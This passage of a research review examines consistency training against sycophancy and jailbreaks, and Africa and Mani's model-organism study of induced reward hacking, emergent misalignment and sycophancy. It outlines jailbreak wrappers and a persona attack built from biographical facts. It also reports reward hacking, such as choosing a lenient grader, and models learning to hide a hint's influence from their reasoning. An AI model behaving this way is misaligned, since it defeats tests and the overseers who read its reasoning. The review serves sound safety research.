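Fresh answers may not be enough to protect a model's abilities. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, report a 28-point drop on MATH-500 after BCT-style fine-tuning, in one of the worse cases. In their alternative, OPCT, the model writes a new reply $y$ to the wrapped prompt at each training step. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each token of that reply as if it were answering the clean prompt, and training reduces the difference

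$$\delta_t=\log p_\theta(y_t\mid p_{\text{wrapped}},y_{<t})-\log p_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y_t\mid p_{\text{clean}},y_{<t}).$$

With OPCT, the model learns from the kind of text it currently produces, whereas BCT trains it to imitate a fixed set of replies. Across three models, the average sycophancy rate fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with the BCT-style method and to 8.1% with OPCT, which also avoided most of the losses in ability.

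### Jailbreaks

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model on data built from the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test. They made several wrapped versions of each request by adding role-play or adversarial text, or by hiding the request in a long list of harmless ones. They kept a pair of clean and wrapped prompts only if the model refused the clean one and answered the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 training examples, depending on the model.

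BCT reduced Gemini's attack success rate (ASR) from 67.8% to 2.9% on ClearHarm, one of the two jailbreak tests, and from 47.2% to 8.4% on the other, a set of human-annotated jailbreak attempts from WildguardTest. The next table shows the average ASR over the two tests and the share of harmless prompts that each model answered, also averaged over two sets.

| Model | ASR: before | BCT | ACT | Harmless prompts answered: before | BCT | ACT |
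|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8% | 9.5% | 19.4% | 82.5% | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9% | 10.5% | 19.1% | 83.9% | 81.3% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 27.0% | 57.8% | 93.8% | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0% | 14.7% | 47.5% | 95.1% | 91.2% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% | 5.7% | 38.1% | 93.8% | 75.5% | 88.3% |

BCT cut the attack success rate by at least 37 points in every model. ACT stopped fewer jailbreaks, especially in the newer models, but had less effect on responses to harmless prompts. Applying both to Gemini gave almost the same result as BCT alone.

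The benefit of fresh answers was less clear here than for sycophancy. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on refusals from its predecessor, 2.0 Flash, its average attack success rate was about 13%, higher than with BCT, but it answered 85% of the harmless prompts. Gemma 3 4B became safer with an older model's refusals than with its own, though it answered fewer harmless prompts. In all three models where the two were compared, MMLU scores were 0.5 to 1.6 points higher with fresh answers than with older ones. The results may be mixed because 2.0 Flash is much closer in ability to 2.5 Flash than GPT-3.5-Turbo is.

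These tests used a fixed collection of attacks, some of which also appeared in training. Han and colleagues ran a harder test by training another language model to find jailbreaks against each defended model. OPCT still resisted nearly 99% of the attacks on harmful requests that were not in its training data. Their paper gives conflicting results for the BCT-style method. According to the abstract, it resisted 87% of the attacks, but according to the introduction, the attacker succeeded on 87% of the requests. So the method may work fairly well against an attacker that adapts to it, or it may hardly help.

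### What the filter does

BCT copies the model's behaviour on clean prompts, even if that behaviour is unsafe. Suppose the support assistant gives harmful answers to 30% of plain requests about account theft, and to 50% of the same requests inside a role-play. Without filtering the data, BCT would train it towards a rate of 30% on the role-play version. If another wrapper had made the assistant suspicious and reduced its rate to 10%, BCT would push that rate up to 30%. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can make a model "consistently *unsafe*" and say that they filtered the data to prevent this. Africa and Mani found that consistency training could increase sycophancy in models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

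The filter keeps only the clean prompts that the model refuses, so every target is a refusal. It also drops pairs where the model already refuses the wrapped prompt, because they would add little to training.

This reintroduces a good deal of supervision. Nobody has to write the refusals, but people chose the harmful requests and the wrappers. The filter also needs some way to tell refusals from answers, and Irpan and colleagues used test sets of harmful and harmless prompts to choose the learning rate. In effect, people label each training example as a request to refuse, and the model supplies only the wording.

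The support company could not rely on the same filter for its live messages. Its assistant may wrongly refuse a plain question about resetting a forgotten password, yet answer it when a customer adds a long explanation. That pair passes the filter, so BCT would teach the assistant to refuse both versions. The filter worked for Irpan and colleagues because they already knew the requests were harmful. Training against sycophancy needs less supervision, because Chua and colleagues used the model's answers to clean prompts whether they were right or wrong.

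### The cost to harmless requests

After BCT, Gemini refused about a quarter of the harmless test prompts, up from about 6%. Most of the increase came from a set written to resemble jailbreaks, where refusals rose from about 2 to about 28 of 105 prompts. Ordinary customers rarely write such prompts, so they would probably notice a smaller effect. The two sets together contain only 191 prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the 75.5% that Gemini answered after BCT runs from 66.5% to 83.8%. Another Gemini model judged which replies were refusals, and it agreed with the researchers on 79% of a sample chosen to be difficult.

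BCT may also have reduced accuracy. Gemini scored 85.4% on MMLU after the jailbreak training, compared with 90.3% in the sycophancy experiment before any training. If both scores come from the same version of the test, accuracy fell by about five points.

The extra refusals probably occurred because the training data contained only refusals, so a model that refused every request would satisfy almost every example. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as a general problem with training for agreement, but they still favour such training. They argue that developers usually grade each answer separately, while faults such as sycophancy appear only when one compares answers. For example, a reply that agrees with the user may look reasonable until the model gives the opposite reply to someone with the opposite opinion.

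Pres and colleagues therefore propose a score $\phi$ for groups of related prompts, which could be 0 when the answers are consistent and −1 when they aren't. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. To rule out such trivial solutions, they add a second objective for the quality of individual answers:

$$\max_\theta\Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_{1:n},y_{1:n})\big]\Big].$$

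In this formula, $x_{1:n}$ are the related prompts, $y_{1:n}$ are the model's answers, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how good each answer is individually, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of consistency. If $\mathcal{L}$ uses correct answers, training needs labels again. Pres and colleagues also allow $\mathcal{L}$ to measure closeness to a reference model, which doesn't require labels. This would discourage the model from suddenly refusing every prompt, but it would also help preserve any faults in the reference model.

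Chua and colleagues mixed ordinary instructions into their data for much the same purpose. Without them, the model scored 8.25 out of 10 on an instruction-following test, compared with 8.41 with them and 8.35 before training. Irpan and colleagues left such data out of the jailbreak runs to compare the methods on their own. They expect that adding harmless examples would reduce the unwanted refusals, which is plausible but not tested in their paper. Some of the loss of helpfulness also came from how they chose the final model, because other BCT settings reduced helpfulness less but gave smaller safety gains.

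Pres and colleagues anticipate the objection that consistency training only replaces one hard task with another, since someone still has to specify which answers should agree. They reply that it is easier to judge whether two answers agree than to write a good one. This seems right when a user gives an opinion about a maths problem. It is less convincing for refusals, where a single word can change whether a request is harmful, so the hard part is deciding whether the two answers should agree.

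### Matching rates instead of whole answers

BCT trains a model to copy the whole clean answer, which never mentions a hint because the clean prompt doesn't contain one. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that this can teach a model to stop mentioning a hint that still influences it. Among replies in which the hint had apparently changed the answer, far fewer mentioned it after BCT. This matters to anyone who reads a model's reasoning to find out why it behaved as it did. Chua and colleagues had little chance to see the effect, because even before training, GPT-3.5-Turbo mentioned the user's suggestion in only 4% of the biased answers they checked.

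The alternative, rate matching, constrains only one chosen behaviour. For each prompt $x$, the system samples many replies and calculates $p_x$, the share that show the behaviour. If $T_i$ is 1 when reply $i$ shows it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r_i=-(p_x-p_{\text{ref}})(T_i-p_x),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the rate on a reference prompt. Suppose a model chooses the hinted option 40% of the time with the hint and 5% without it. A reply to the hinted prompt that chooses this option gets $-0.35\times0.6=-0.21$, and one that doesn't gets $+0.14$. The reward ignores the rest of the reply, so the model may mention the hint or not.

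Imran and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with one kind of hint and tested them on six. BCT worked better than rate matching on the hint used in training. On the other five, the two methods helped Llama about equally, but only rate matching clearly improved GPT-OSS on average. Rate matching mostly did not reduce how often the models mentioned the hints, except that GPT-OSS mentioned the trained hint less. It needed 64 questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but required 16,384 sampled replies. The test questions were so hard that accuracy stayed at about 25% or lower, and some of the apparent effect of a hint may come from a model guessing differently the second time.

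In principle, rate matching doesn't need a clean prompt. It can train every prompt in a related group towards the group's average rate. But this is untested, because all of the paper's experiments used pairs of prompts with and without a hint. Averaging could also weaken refusals. If the assistant refuses a kind of request 98% of the time in English and 60% in Swahili, the average is 79%, and training towards it would weaken the English refusals. Using the group's lowest rate of harmful responses as the reference would pull the Swahili behaviour towards the English. But someone has to know which direction is safe, and in BCT the filter supplied that knowledge.

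### Wrappers and natural shifts

Researchers designed nearly all of these wrappers and trained the models before deployment on prompts prepared for the purpose. BCT worked well on the human-annotated jailbreak attempts in WildguardTest, which are closer to what a deployed model might receive. But these prompts are attacks, and entering a new market also changes how a model's ordinary users write.

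One of Chua and colleagues' tests comes closer to this kind of change. They wrote ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions and used entropy to measure how much the model's answers varied across them. The entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after either BCT or the control training, so learning to ignore a user's suggestion did not make the model's answers more consistent when a question was reworded.

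For the support assistant, one could treat an English request as the clean prompt and its Swahili translation as the wrapped one. BCT would train the assistant to reply to Swahili speakers in English, unless someone translated the targets first. Rate matching seems a better fit, because it could match how often the assistant refuses in the two languages while still letting it answer in Swahili. It would still need pairs of equivalent requests and a judge that detects refusals equally well in both languages.

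## When does consistency training strengthen bad behaviour?

Consistency training copies a model's own behaviour, including its faults. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested how it affects four deliberately induced faults. It usually reduced two of them and had no consistent effect on a third, but it seldom reduced the fourth, sycophancy, which rose on average. When the models trained on answers they had generated, however, nearly all of the average rise in sycophancy came from a single model. The largest reductions in the other faults came from methods that apparently left the models barely able to answer questions. The paper is titled *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, but ICML, a large machine-learning conference, listed it in 2026 as *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*, which describes the results better.

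### Models with known faults

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to show a known fault so that they can study it. Africa and Mani made 108 of them. They gave four faults to each of five open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, its Instruct version, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B), using five random seeds each time. They also gave each fault once to two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The faults were:

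- Reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. The models learned from about 1,000 examples, such as code that contains only the answers to the expected tests. One kind of test task let the model choose its own grader, to see whether it picked a lenient one.
- Emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on something narrow, in this case risky financial advice. The test had 56 open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.
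- A spurious correlation, which is a pattern in the training data that doesn't hold elsewhere. In the training set, restaurant reviews that mentioned "ambiance" were always positive and the rest were always negative. The 4,279 test reviews broke this pattern.
- Sycophancy. The models trained on about 20 problems in which a user proposed a correct greatest common divisor and the assistant confirmed it. In the test, the user proposed a wrong one.

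Africa and Mani induced a fault in a model, then had the faulty model produce pseudo-labels for held-out prompts (500 in their worked example) using self-confidence, diverse decoding, multi-view consistency, self-refinement or self-rewarding. They fine-tuned the model on these pseudo-labels and compared how often the fault occurred before and after. For ACT and BCT, they instead trained directly on pairs of clean and wrapped prompts.

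The changes varied so much between runs that Africa and Mani mainly measure sign consistency, the share of runs in which the fault's rate fell. They would expect about 50% if training had no systematic effect. However, a run with no change counts the same as a rise, so a run in which the model agrees with every wrong answer both before and after training lowers the sign consistency, even though sycophancy had no room to increase.

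### How often the faults fell

The paper's main figures combine all seven methods and all model sizes. The table also shows the five pseudo-label methods alone on the smaller models. (The main text counts 602 runs in total, but the results tables contain 682, because ACT and BCT had 80 runs each.)

| Fault | Average rate before | Fell: all runs | Fell: pseudo-label methods, smaller models | Average change in those smaller-model runs, in points |
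|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 63% | 58% | −9.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 72% | 61% | −1.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | 50% | 46% | −0.3 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 25% | 24% | +4.1 |

The evidence that pseudo-labels reduce reward hacking is weaker than the 63% suggests. In the smaller models, reward hacking fell in 72 of 125 runs, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. The statistical tests also treat runs as independent, although several methods started from the same organism. The 174 sycophancy runs, for instance, came from at most 27 organisms.

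Sycophancy rose by an average of 4.1 points across the five models, but almost all of that came from Llama-3.1-8B, where it rose by 19.8 points. The rise in the other four averaged only about 0.2 points. Yet sycophancy fell in only about a quarter of all these runs, so many of the other runs probably changed little or not at all.

Results also depended heavily on the method. Diverse decoding cut reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, and by 61.3 points in Llama-3.1-8B, while self-rewarding cut it by only 1.5 points on average.

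### Large effects from ACT and BCT

ACT and BCT changed the rates much more. Each cell in the next table shows the average change in percentage points over 20 runs and the share of runs in which the fault rate fell.

| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 (100%) | −48.5 (95%) |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 (95%) | −17.5 (95%) |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 (30%) | −13.2 (70%) |
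| Sycophancy | +18.8 (10%) | +10.0 (35%) |

The models seem to have lost most of their abilities, even though these look like the strongest results in the paper. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, they averaged 28.2% after ACT and 25.7% after BCT. On GPQA, which also has four options per question, they scored 5.0% and 1.5%. Scores that far below chance suggest that the models often failed to give a usable answer.

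Some of the fall in reward hacking may be a loss of ability, because a model that can no longer write code also can't cheat on coding tests. Similarly, a model that can't calculate a greatest common divisor may be more likely to accept the user's answer. Loss of ability is less likely to explain the emergent misalignment results, because the evaluation discarded incoherent answers, though it would still count a bland but readable answer as aligned.

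The paper's MMLU tables conflict, so it is uncertain how much worse these methods do than the others. The 482 pseudo-label runs on the smaller models average about 52% when grouped by method, but the same number of runs averages about 33% when grouped by starting model.

The follow-up *two more methods for consistency training and some new ways 1*, by Gautam, Shah and colleagues and supervised by Africa, also reports problems with training on internal activity. In their tests, BCT worked well against two kinds of attack, while methods that match internal representations either failed or suppressed harmless behaviour too. In one attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply. In the other, the attacker uses examples in the prompt to establish a persona.

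### Does choosing among answers cause the change?

Selecting answers by score makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it. Africa and Mani checked this by sorting answers into ten groups by score and measuring how often the fault appeared in each. When diverse decoding's ranking model scored the 70B Instruct model's answers, the rate of reward hacking varied only between 47% and 56% across the groups. If the rate changes steadily with score over that range, choosing the best of three independent answers would change the rate of reward hacking in the labels by only about 2.5 percentage points. Most of the other fault rates also varied little with score, including those for sycophancy.

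The clearest exception was reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the rate ranged from about 86% to 93%. Africa and Mani present this as a case where selection should strengthen reward hacking, but they also state that the highest-scoring answers had the lowest rate, which means selection should weaken it. Diverse decoding did reduce reward hacking in this model, by 36.7 points, but a 7-point range is far too small to explain such a large fall.

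Another test measured reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B while varying the number of candidates from 1 to 16. Even with one candidate, which leaves nothing to select, reward hacking fell by 22.0% with self-rewarding and 17.1% with self-confidence. More candidates gave no consistent improvement, and with diverse decoding, reward hacking rose by 9.8% at two candidates.

These percentages are probably relative changes, not percentage points. Another experiment with the same starting rate, 22.78%, reports a fall of 39.0%, and a rate of 22.78% can't fall by 39 points. The starting rate also equals 41 in 180, and nearly every change in the table is a multiple of 1/41. If each test had 180 answers, the 22.0% fall amounts to nine fewer hacked answers, or 5 points, which is well within sampling error. The experiment was therefore too small to show whether one candidate works as well as many.

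Two controls are more useful. In greedy self-training, the model trains on one answer per prompt, which it generates by always choosing the most likely next token. The other control uses a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, to pick the best of several answers. Both covered four of the five smaller models, leaving out GPT-OSS-20B. The table compares the controls with the pseudo-label methods, again in percentage points.

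| Source of the pseudo-label | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy | Runs in which sycophancy fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 | 30% |
| Separate reward model | −6.2 | −0.5 | +1.7 | +1.5 | 10% |
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 | 12% |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 | 42% |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 | 20% |
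| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 | 24% |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 | 24% |

Greedy self-training reduced reward hacking more than three of the five pseudo-label methods did, so training on the model's own answers alone could account for much of the reduction. Africa and Mani also conclude that selection and scoring drive the rise in sycophancy, because greedy self-training did not raise average sycophancy. But by the paper's main measure, greedy self-training was barely different, with sycophancy falling in only 30% of its runs, compared with 24% for self-refinement and self-rewarding.

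Selection among candidate answers also doesn't explain well which methods raised sycophancy. Three of the four pseudo-label methods that raised it don't select among candidates: self-refinement rewrites an answer, self-rewarding adds a grade to it, and multi-view consistency drops some prompts. Diverse decoding does select among candidates, but it slightly lowered sycophancy.

Multi-view consistency offers the cleanest comparison with the greedy control because it also generates its standard answers greedily and differs mainly in its filter for agreement. On the same models and seeds, it raised sycophancy by 7.2 points more than greedy self-training did (p = 0.042). Africa and Mani warn that differences in sampling temperature may distort their comparisons, but that shouldn't affect this one. Filtering for agreement may therefore leave a higher share of sycophantic answers. However, this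 was the only paired sycophancy comparison to reach significance, and the p-value isn't corrected for multiple comparisons.

The reward model's small effect on sycophancy is consistent with *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which shows that picking the best of several answers amplifies a behaviour if it is over-represented among the highest-reward answers. Measuring whether the Skywork model scores answers that agree with the user above answers that correct them would show whether this happened here.

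### Is distribution shift the main cause?

Africa and Mani instead blame the difference between the pseudo-labels and the model's ordinary answers, which they call a "distributional shift". (It doesn't involve new kinds of input.)

Their best evidence comes from replacing some of the pseudo-labels with answers from other models. The relative fall in reward hacking grew from 19.5% to 39.0% when half the labels came from an 8B Llama model without the induced fault, but shrank from 24.9% to 2.4% when half came from a stronger 70B Instruct model. Both starting figures come from runs with no labels replaced, so the gap between them gives some idea of the noise. Each figure averages five methods, which makes the contrast less likely to be chance than the results for different numbers of candidates. It suggests that which model wrote a label can matter more than how capable that model is.

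The other evidence, from the flat score curves and the runs with one candidate, counts against selection but doesn't directly support distribution shift. Africa and Mani never measure this shift. It would be useful to measure it in each run and check whether larger shifts go with larger changes in behaviour.

Even then, the size of the shift wouldn't predict whether a fault becomes more or less common. How often the fault appears in the pseudo-labels would be more informative. If a model normally hacks 76% of tasks but only 60% of its pseudo-labels contain a hack, training should reduce reward hacking. A control trained on ordinary samples at temperature 1 would also help, because it involves no such shift.

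So a difference between pseudo-labels and ordinary answers probably contributes to the results, but the experiments don't establish it as the main cause.

### Brittle and coherent faults

To explain why the same training reduces reward hacking but not sycophancy, Africa and Mani suggest that some faults are more stable than others. A brittle fault appears in some samples or prompt formats but not others, so a method that rewards agreement across them should weaken it. A coherent fault appears in nearly every version of the answer, so the same method should reinforce it. Cheating on a coding test requires a trick that fits that test, but a sycophantic model can say "Yes, that's correct" to any wrong answer a user proposes.

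An 8B and a 70B Instruct model each produced pseudo-labels for the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two models' answers was about ten times as high for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacks varied widely.

This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. The comparison is between two models, but the explanation is about one model's answers under different samples or formats. Coding answers would also vary more than short confirmations of a calculation even if neither contained a fault. And the paper calls emergent misalignment "coherent" when defining it, then lists it among the brittle faults after finding that training reduced it.

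The 70B experiments raise another difficulty. They used the five pseudo-label methods on two models, with one seed each, for ten runs per fault.

| Fault | Fell: smaller models | Fell: 70B models | Average change at 70B, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 58% | 0% | +23.0 |
| Emergent misalignment | 61% | 100% | −22.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 46% | 90% | −25.5 |
| Sycophancy | 24% | 40% | +8.2 |

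Reward hacking did not fall in any of the ten runs. The reversal was probably largest for diverse decoding, which had reduced reward hacking most in the smaller models. Including the two 70B runs shrinks its average reduction from 27.7 to 21.5 points, which implies that reward hacking rose by an average of about 56 points in those two runs.

Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently. That is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and did not measure coherence separately for the two sizes. The 70B models also trained with a lower learning rate and usually for more epochs, so size was not the only difference. Africa and Mani call these results exploratory, and ten runs from two organisms are too few to support a much stronger claim.

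The explanation could still be useful if it made correct predictions. Before training, a researcher could count how often a model's fault persists after each change of format or sample that the method uses, then predict whether training will make the fault more common. This test would also have a practical use. AISI, where Africa and Mani work, says in its research agenda that some of these methods could cause misalignment and that researchers should ideally identify those methods in advance.

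### Base and instruction-tuned models

The 19.8-point rise in sycophancy occurred in a base model. In the Instruct version of the same model, sycophancy fell by 0.2 points on average. Reward hacking fell by about the same amount in both, 16.0 points in the base model and 14.9 in the Instruct model.

Africa and Mani credit this difference to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer, and they describe it as strongly protective against the rise in sycophancy. This is encouraging because companies usually deploy instruction-tuned models. But they compared only one pair of models, and the Instruct organism may have had less room to become more sycophantic. The two organisms' starting rates would show whether it did.

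RLHF may also not protect models in general. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, cites work by Shapira and Benade showing that RLHF can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on bias in people's comparisons of answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of such comparisons. People often favoured the more validating answer in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, but often chose against it in Community Alignment. A model trained on different preference data from Llama's might therefore lack the same protection.

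*From Preference Data to Personalization* also points out that when many users in a dataset are right, a model may learn to agree with users in general. Africa and Mani induced sycophancy this way by training models only on examples in which the user was right. If the users in the held-out problems were also right, the model would be correct every time it confirmed their answers, but training on those confirmations could still make it more sycophantic.

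### Harmful requests

Africa and Mani used StrongREJECT to test whether training affected other safety behaviour. The benchmark consists of forbidden requests, and a higher score means the model gave more harmful help. The models with induced faults averaged 0.003 before consistency training and 0.113 afterwards. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

A lower StrongREJECT score means a safer model. The scores are read correctly in the main text and in an appendix caption, but the wrong way round in the appendix's discussion, where this error leads to the conclusion that consistency training largely restored safety. In the 46.5% of runs counted there as improving on both the induced fault and StrongREJECT, the induced fault fell but harmful compliance rose.

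This doesn't necessarily mean the models lost refusals. Llama-3.1-8B is a base model without safety training, so refusals are an unlikely reason for a score near zero. The benchmark also gives low scores to vague or useless answers, and a model that has just trained on a narrow task may give many of those. Further training could restore its ability to answer both ordinary and harmful requests. The low final scores for ACT (0.050) and BCT (0.015) fit this reading, because those models could barely answer anything.

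Two missing measurements would help separate lost refusals from regained ability. StrongREJECT scores for the original models would show whether training raised harmful compliance above its normal level or only back towards it. Scores for the greedy control would show whether the rise depends on consistency training or follows from any training on the model's own answers. The size of the rise is also uncertain, because another table in the appendix gives an average final score of 0.067.

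On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the pseudo-label methods ended with scores between 34.7% and 39.0%, ACT with 6.0% and BCT with 1.2%. The paper gives no scores from before consistency training, so it is unclear from these results whether honesty improved or declined.

### Why sycophancy fell for Irpan and colleagues

BCT reduced sycophancy in every model that Irpan and colleagues tested, but raised it by 10 points on average in Africa and Mani's experiments. Africa and Mani attribute this to how the models answered clean prompts. Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, which usually give their own best answer to a clean prompt. Africa and Mani started with models that they had already made sycophantic, so the answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic too, and BCT trained the models to reproduce that sycophancy.

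This is probably part of the reason. It is also consistent with the fall in emergent misalignment, because Africa and Mani induced that misalignment using only the wrapped prompts, in which users say they are willing to take big risks. The models may therefore have given safer advice on the clean prompts, and BCT would then train them to give the same advice on the wrapped ones. *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training* proposes consistency training for a similar case, where a model normally behaves well but misbehaves when the prompt resembles one used in its training.

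For sycophancy, however, the paper's example of a clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, so there is no opinion for the model to agree with. The model organism may have learned to open every such answer with a confirmation, which would become sycophantic once copied to a prompt containing a wrong suggestion. Reading the models' answers to clean prompts would show whether they did this.

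The two teams also implemented BCT differently. Irpan and colleagues trained the model to reproduce its answer to the clean prompt. Africa and Mani's main text describes the same procedure, but their appendix describes matching the model's next-token predictions over the final stretch of the two prompts. In their example, one prompt ends with the numbers 56 and 21, and the other ends with "Is this right?" Training a model to make the same predictions after unrelated words could damage it, which might explain the MMLU scores near chance. The models that Irpan and colleagues trained to reduce sycophancy kept nearly all of their MMLU accuracy.

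Running Africa and Mani's code on the same models without the induced fault would test these explanations. If sycophancy fell, the clean behaviour probably caused the disagreement, and if it rose again, the implementation probably did.

### Induced faults and ordinary ones

A fault learned from 20 examples may behave differently from one that develops during ordinary training. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues that existing model organisms, including some with emergent misalignment, behave unrealistically. Recently induced faults may also be unusually easy to remove, because further fine-tuning on almost anything can partly overwrite them. The fall in reward hacking under greedy self-training would be consistent with this. Consistency training might therefore reduce natural faults less than it reduced the induced ones.

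Africa and Mani dropped runs in which the first stage did not induce the fault, which may also have made the remaining faults look easier to reduce. Dropping them is reasonable, but some organisms that passed will have done so partly by luck, and their measured fault rates would tend to fall on a second test even without training. This matters most for emergent misalignment, where the pseudo-label methods reduced the rate by an average of only 1.8 points.

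GPT-4o judged emergent misalignment and sycophancy. For emergent misalignment, Africa and Mani tried five cut-offs for what counts as misaligned, and misalignment fell in at least 96% of 75 runs at every cut-off. The choice of cut-off therefore doesn't seem to matter, though this doesn't test whether the judge's scores are accurate. It is unclear why the share is so much higher than the 61% for the pseudo-label methods in the main results.

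None of the four faults involved a model deliberately hiding its aims. Africa and Mani expect such deception to be coherent. If so, their explanation predicts that consistency training would strengthen it, but they did not test this.

The experiments also did not test adaptation to a new kind of input. The models updated without human labels, but on held-out prompts from the same kinds of data that had induced the faults. For the support assistant, the closest equivalent test would be to train it on its own answers to Swahili messages, then measure how often it agrees with wrong claims in both Swahili and English.

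## Do safety gains carry over to other kinds of input?

A safety gain on one kind of input sometimes carries over to others, but developers can't rely on it. Training a model against one fault has reduced some other faults and made others much worse. A model that learns to work with an unfamiliar form of text can become nearly as capable in it as in ordinary text, yet refuse far fewer harmful requests written that way. Training on unlabelled data in new languages has made models less safe in English, but the researchers who measured this did not test safety in the new languages.

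### From one fault to another

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained models against several faults and checked whether the benefit spread. They compared BCT and ACT with two new methods that match other internal quantities between the clean and wrapped prompts. Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it processes the current one. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) matches the activations inside the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately after attention has gathered information from the others. If $h_{t,\ell}$ stands for these activations at token $t$ and layer $\ell$ on the clean prompt, and $\tilde h_{t,\ell}$ for those on the wrapped prompt, the loss is

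$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLPCT}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\left[1-\frac{\tilde h_{t,\ell}\cdot h_{t,\ell}}{\|\tilde h_{t,\ell}\|\,\|h_{t,\ell}\|}\right].$$

The loss is zero when the two sets of activations point in the same direction. Training adjusts only the attention weights, so it has to change which information reaches the feed-forward blocks.

To test transfer, Gautam and colleagues trained three copies of Gemma-3-27B, each against one fault, and tested every copy on four.

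| Training | Sycophancy ratio | Jailbreak ASR (ClearHarm) | Frustration (0–10) | Prefill effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Against sycophancy (MLPCT) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Against jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Against frustration (BCT) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Lower is better in every column. The sycophancy ratio measures how much misleading hints sway the model relative to before training. The frustration score measures how distressed the model's replies sound when a user repeatedly rejects its answers to maths puzzles. The prefill effect is the rise in harmful compliance when an attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply.

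Training on jailbreaks cut the sycophancy ratio from 1.00 to 0.42, although the training data contained no sycophancy prompts. Training the model to stay calm under rejection raised the jailbreak attack success rate from 0.49 to 0.87. Gautam and colleagues explain both results by whether the two situations call for the same response. A jailbreak and a misleading hint both press the model to go along with something it should resist, so learning to resist one should help with the other. A model that has learned to stay calm and keep helping will also help when the request is dangerous.

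The explanation is plausible, but the table doesn't fit it very well. If a shared response were all that mattered, transfer should work about equally in both directions. Yet jailbreak training reduced frustration almost as much as frustration training did, while frustration training made jailbreaks much more successful. The jailbreak training also failed at its own task, leaving the ASR at 0.51, so it is hard to see how a firmer habit of refusal could have spread from there to sycophancy. (BCT had worked well against jailbreaks on the same model when Irpan and colleagues tried it.)

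Fine-tuning alone could also explain the rise to 0.87. Training on harmless data can weaken refusals even when the data doesn't teach calmness, and the frustration data consisted of composed, helpful replies, which the researchers had edited for tone. Training a fourth copy on the model's ordinary replies to ordinary prompts would show how much of each change comes from fine-tuning alone, as the control did in Chua and colleagues' experiments.

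A lower score in the prefill column also does not necessarily mean a safer model, because the score is the compliance rate with the attack minus the rate without it. Suppose a model complies with 10% of plain harmful requests and 62% of prefilled ones, for a score of 0.52. If training raised those rates to 40% and 80%, the score would fall to 0.40 even though the model complied more often in both cases. This could explain the improved prefill score of the frustration-trained copy, whose jailbreak ASR rose by 38 points.

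All the figures come from one model, and each fault appears with only one training method, so the table can't separate the effect of the fault from that of the method. The models also trained on prompts researchers built for the purpose, so this tests transfer rather than adaptation to live traffic.

Safety gains seemed to transfer better between examples of the same fault in one case. An attacker can get a model to speak as a figure such as Hitler by listing harmless-sounding biographical facts about him. Gautam and colleagues trained on facts about Hitler alone and tested 44 personas, 43 of which were absent from the training data. BCT and MLPCT stopped the model from adopting any of the 44. However, none of the four methods stopped the attack when the facts came after the question instead of before it, and none helped on a second sycophancy benchmark.

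### From ordinary text to a new form

In the persona attack, the model could read both versions equally well, but a deployed model may also have to learn a form of input that it can't yet read. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) created such a case in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, using artificial rules to change how text looks while keeping its meaning. They taught models to work with the rewritten text, then measured ability and refusals on both the original and rewritten text.

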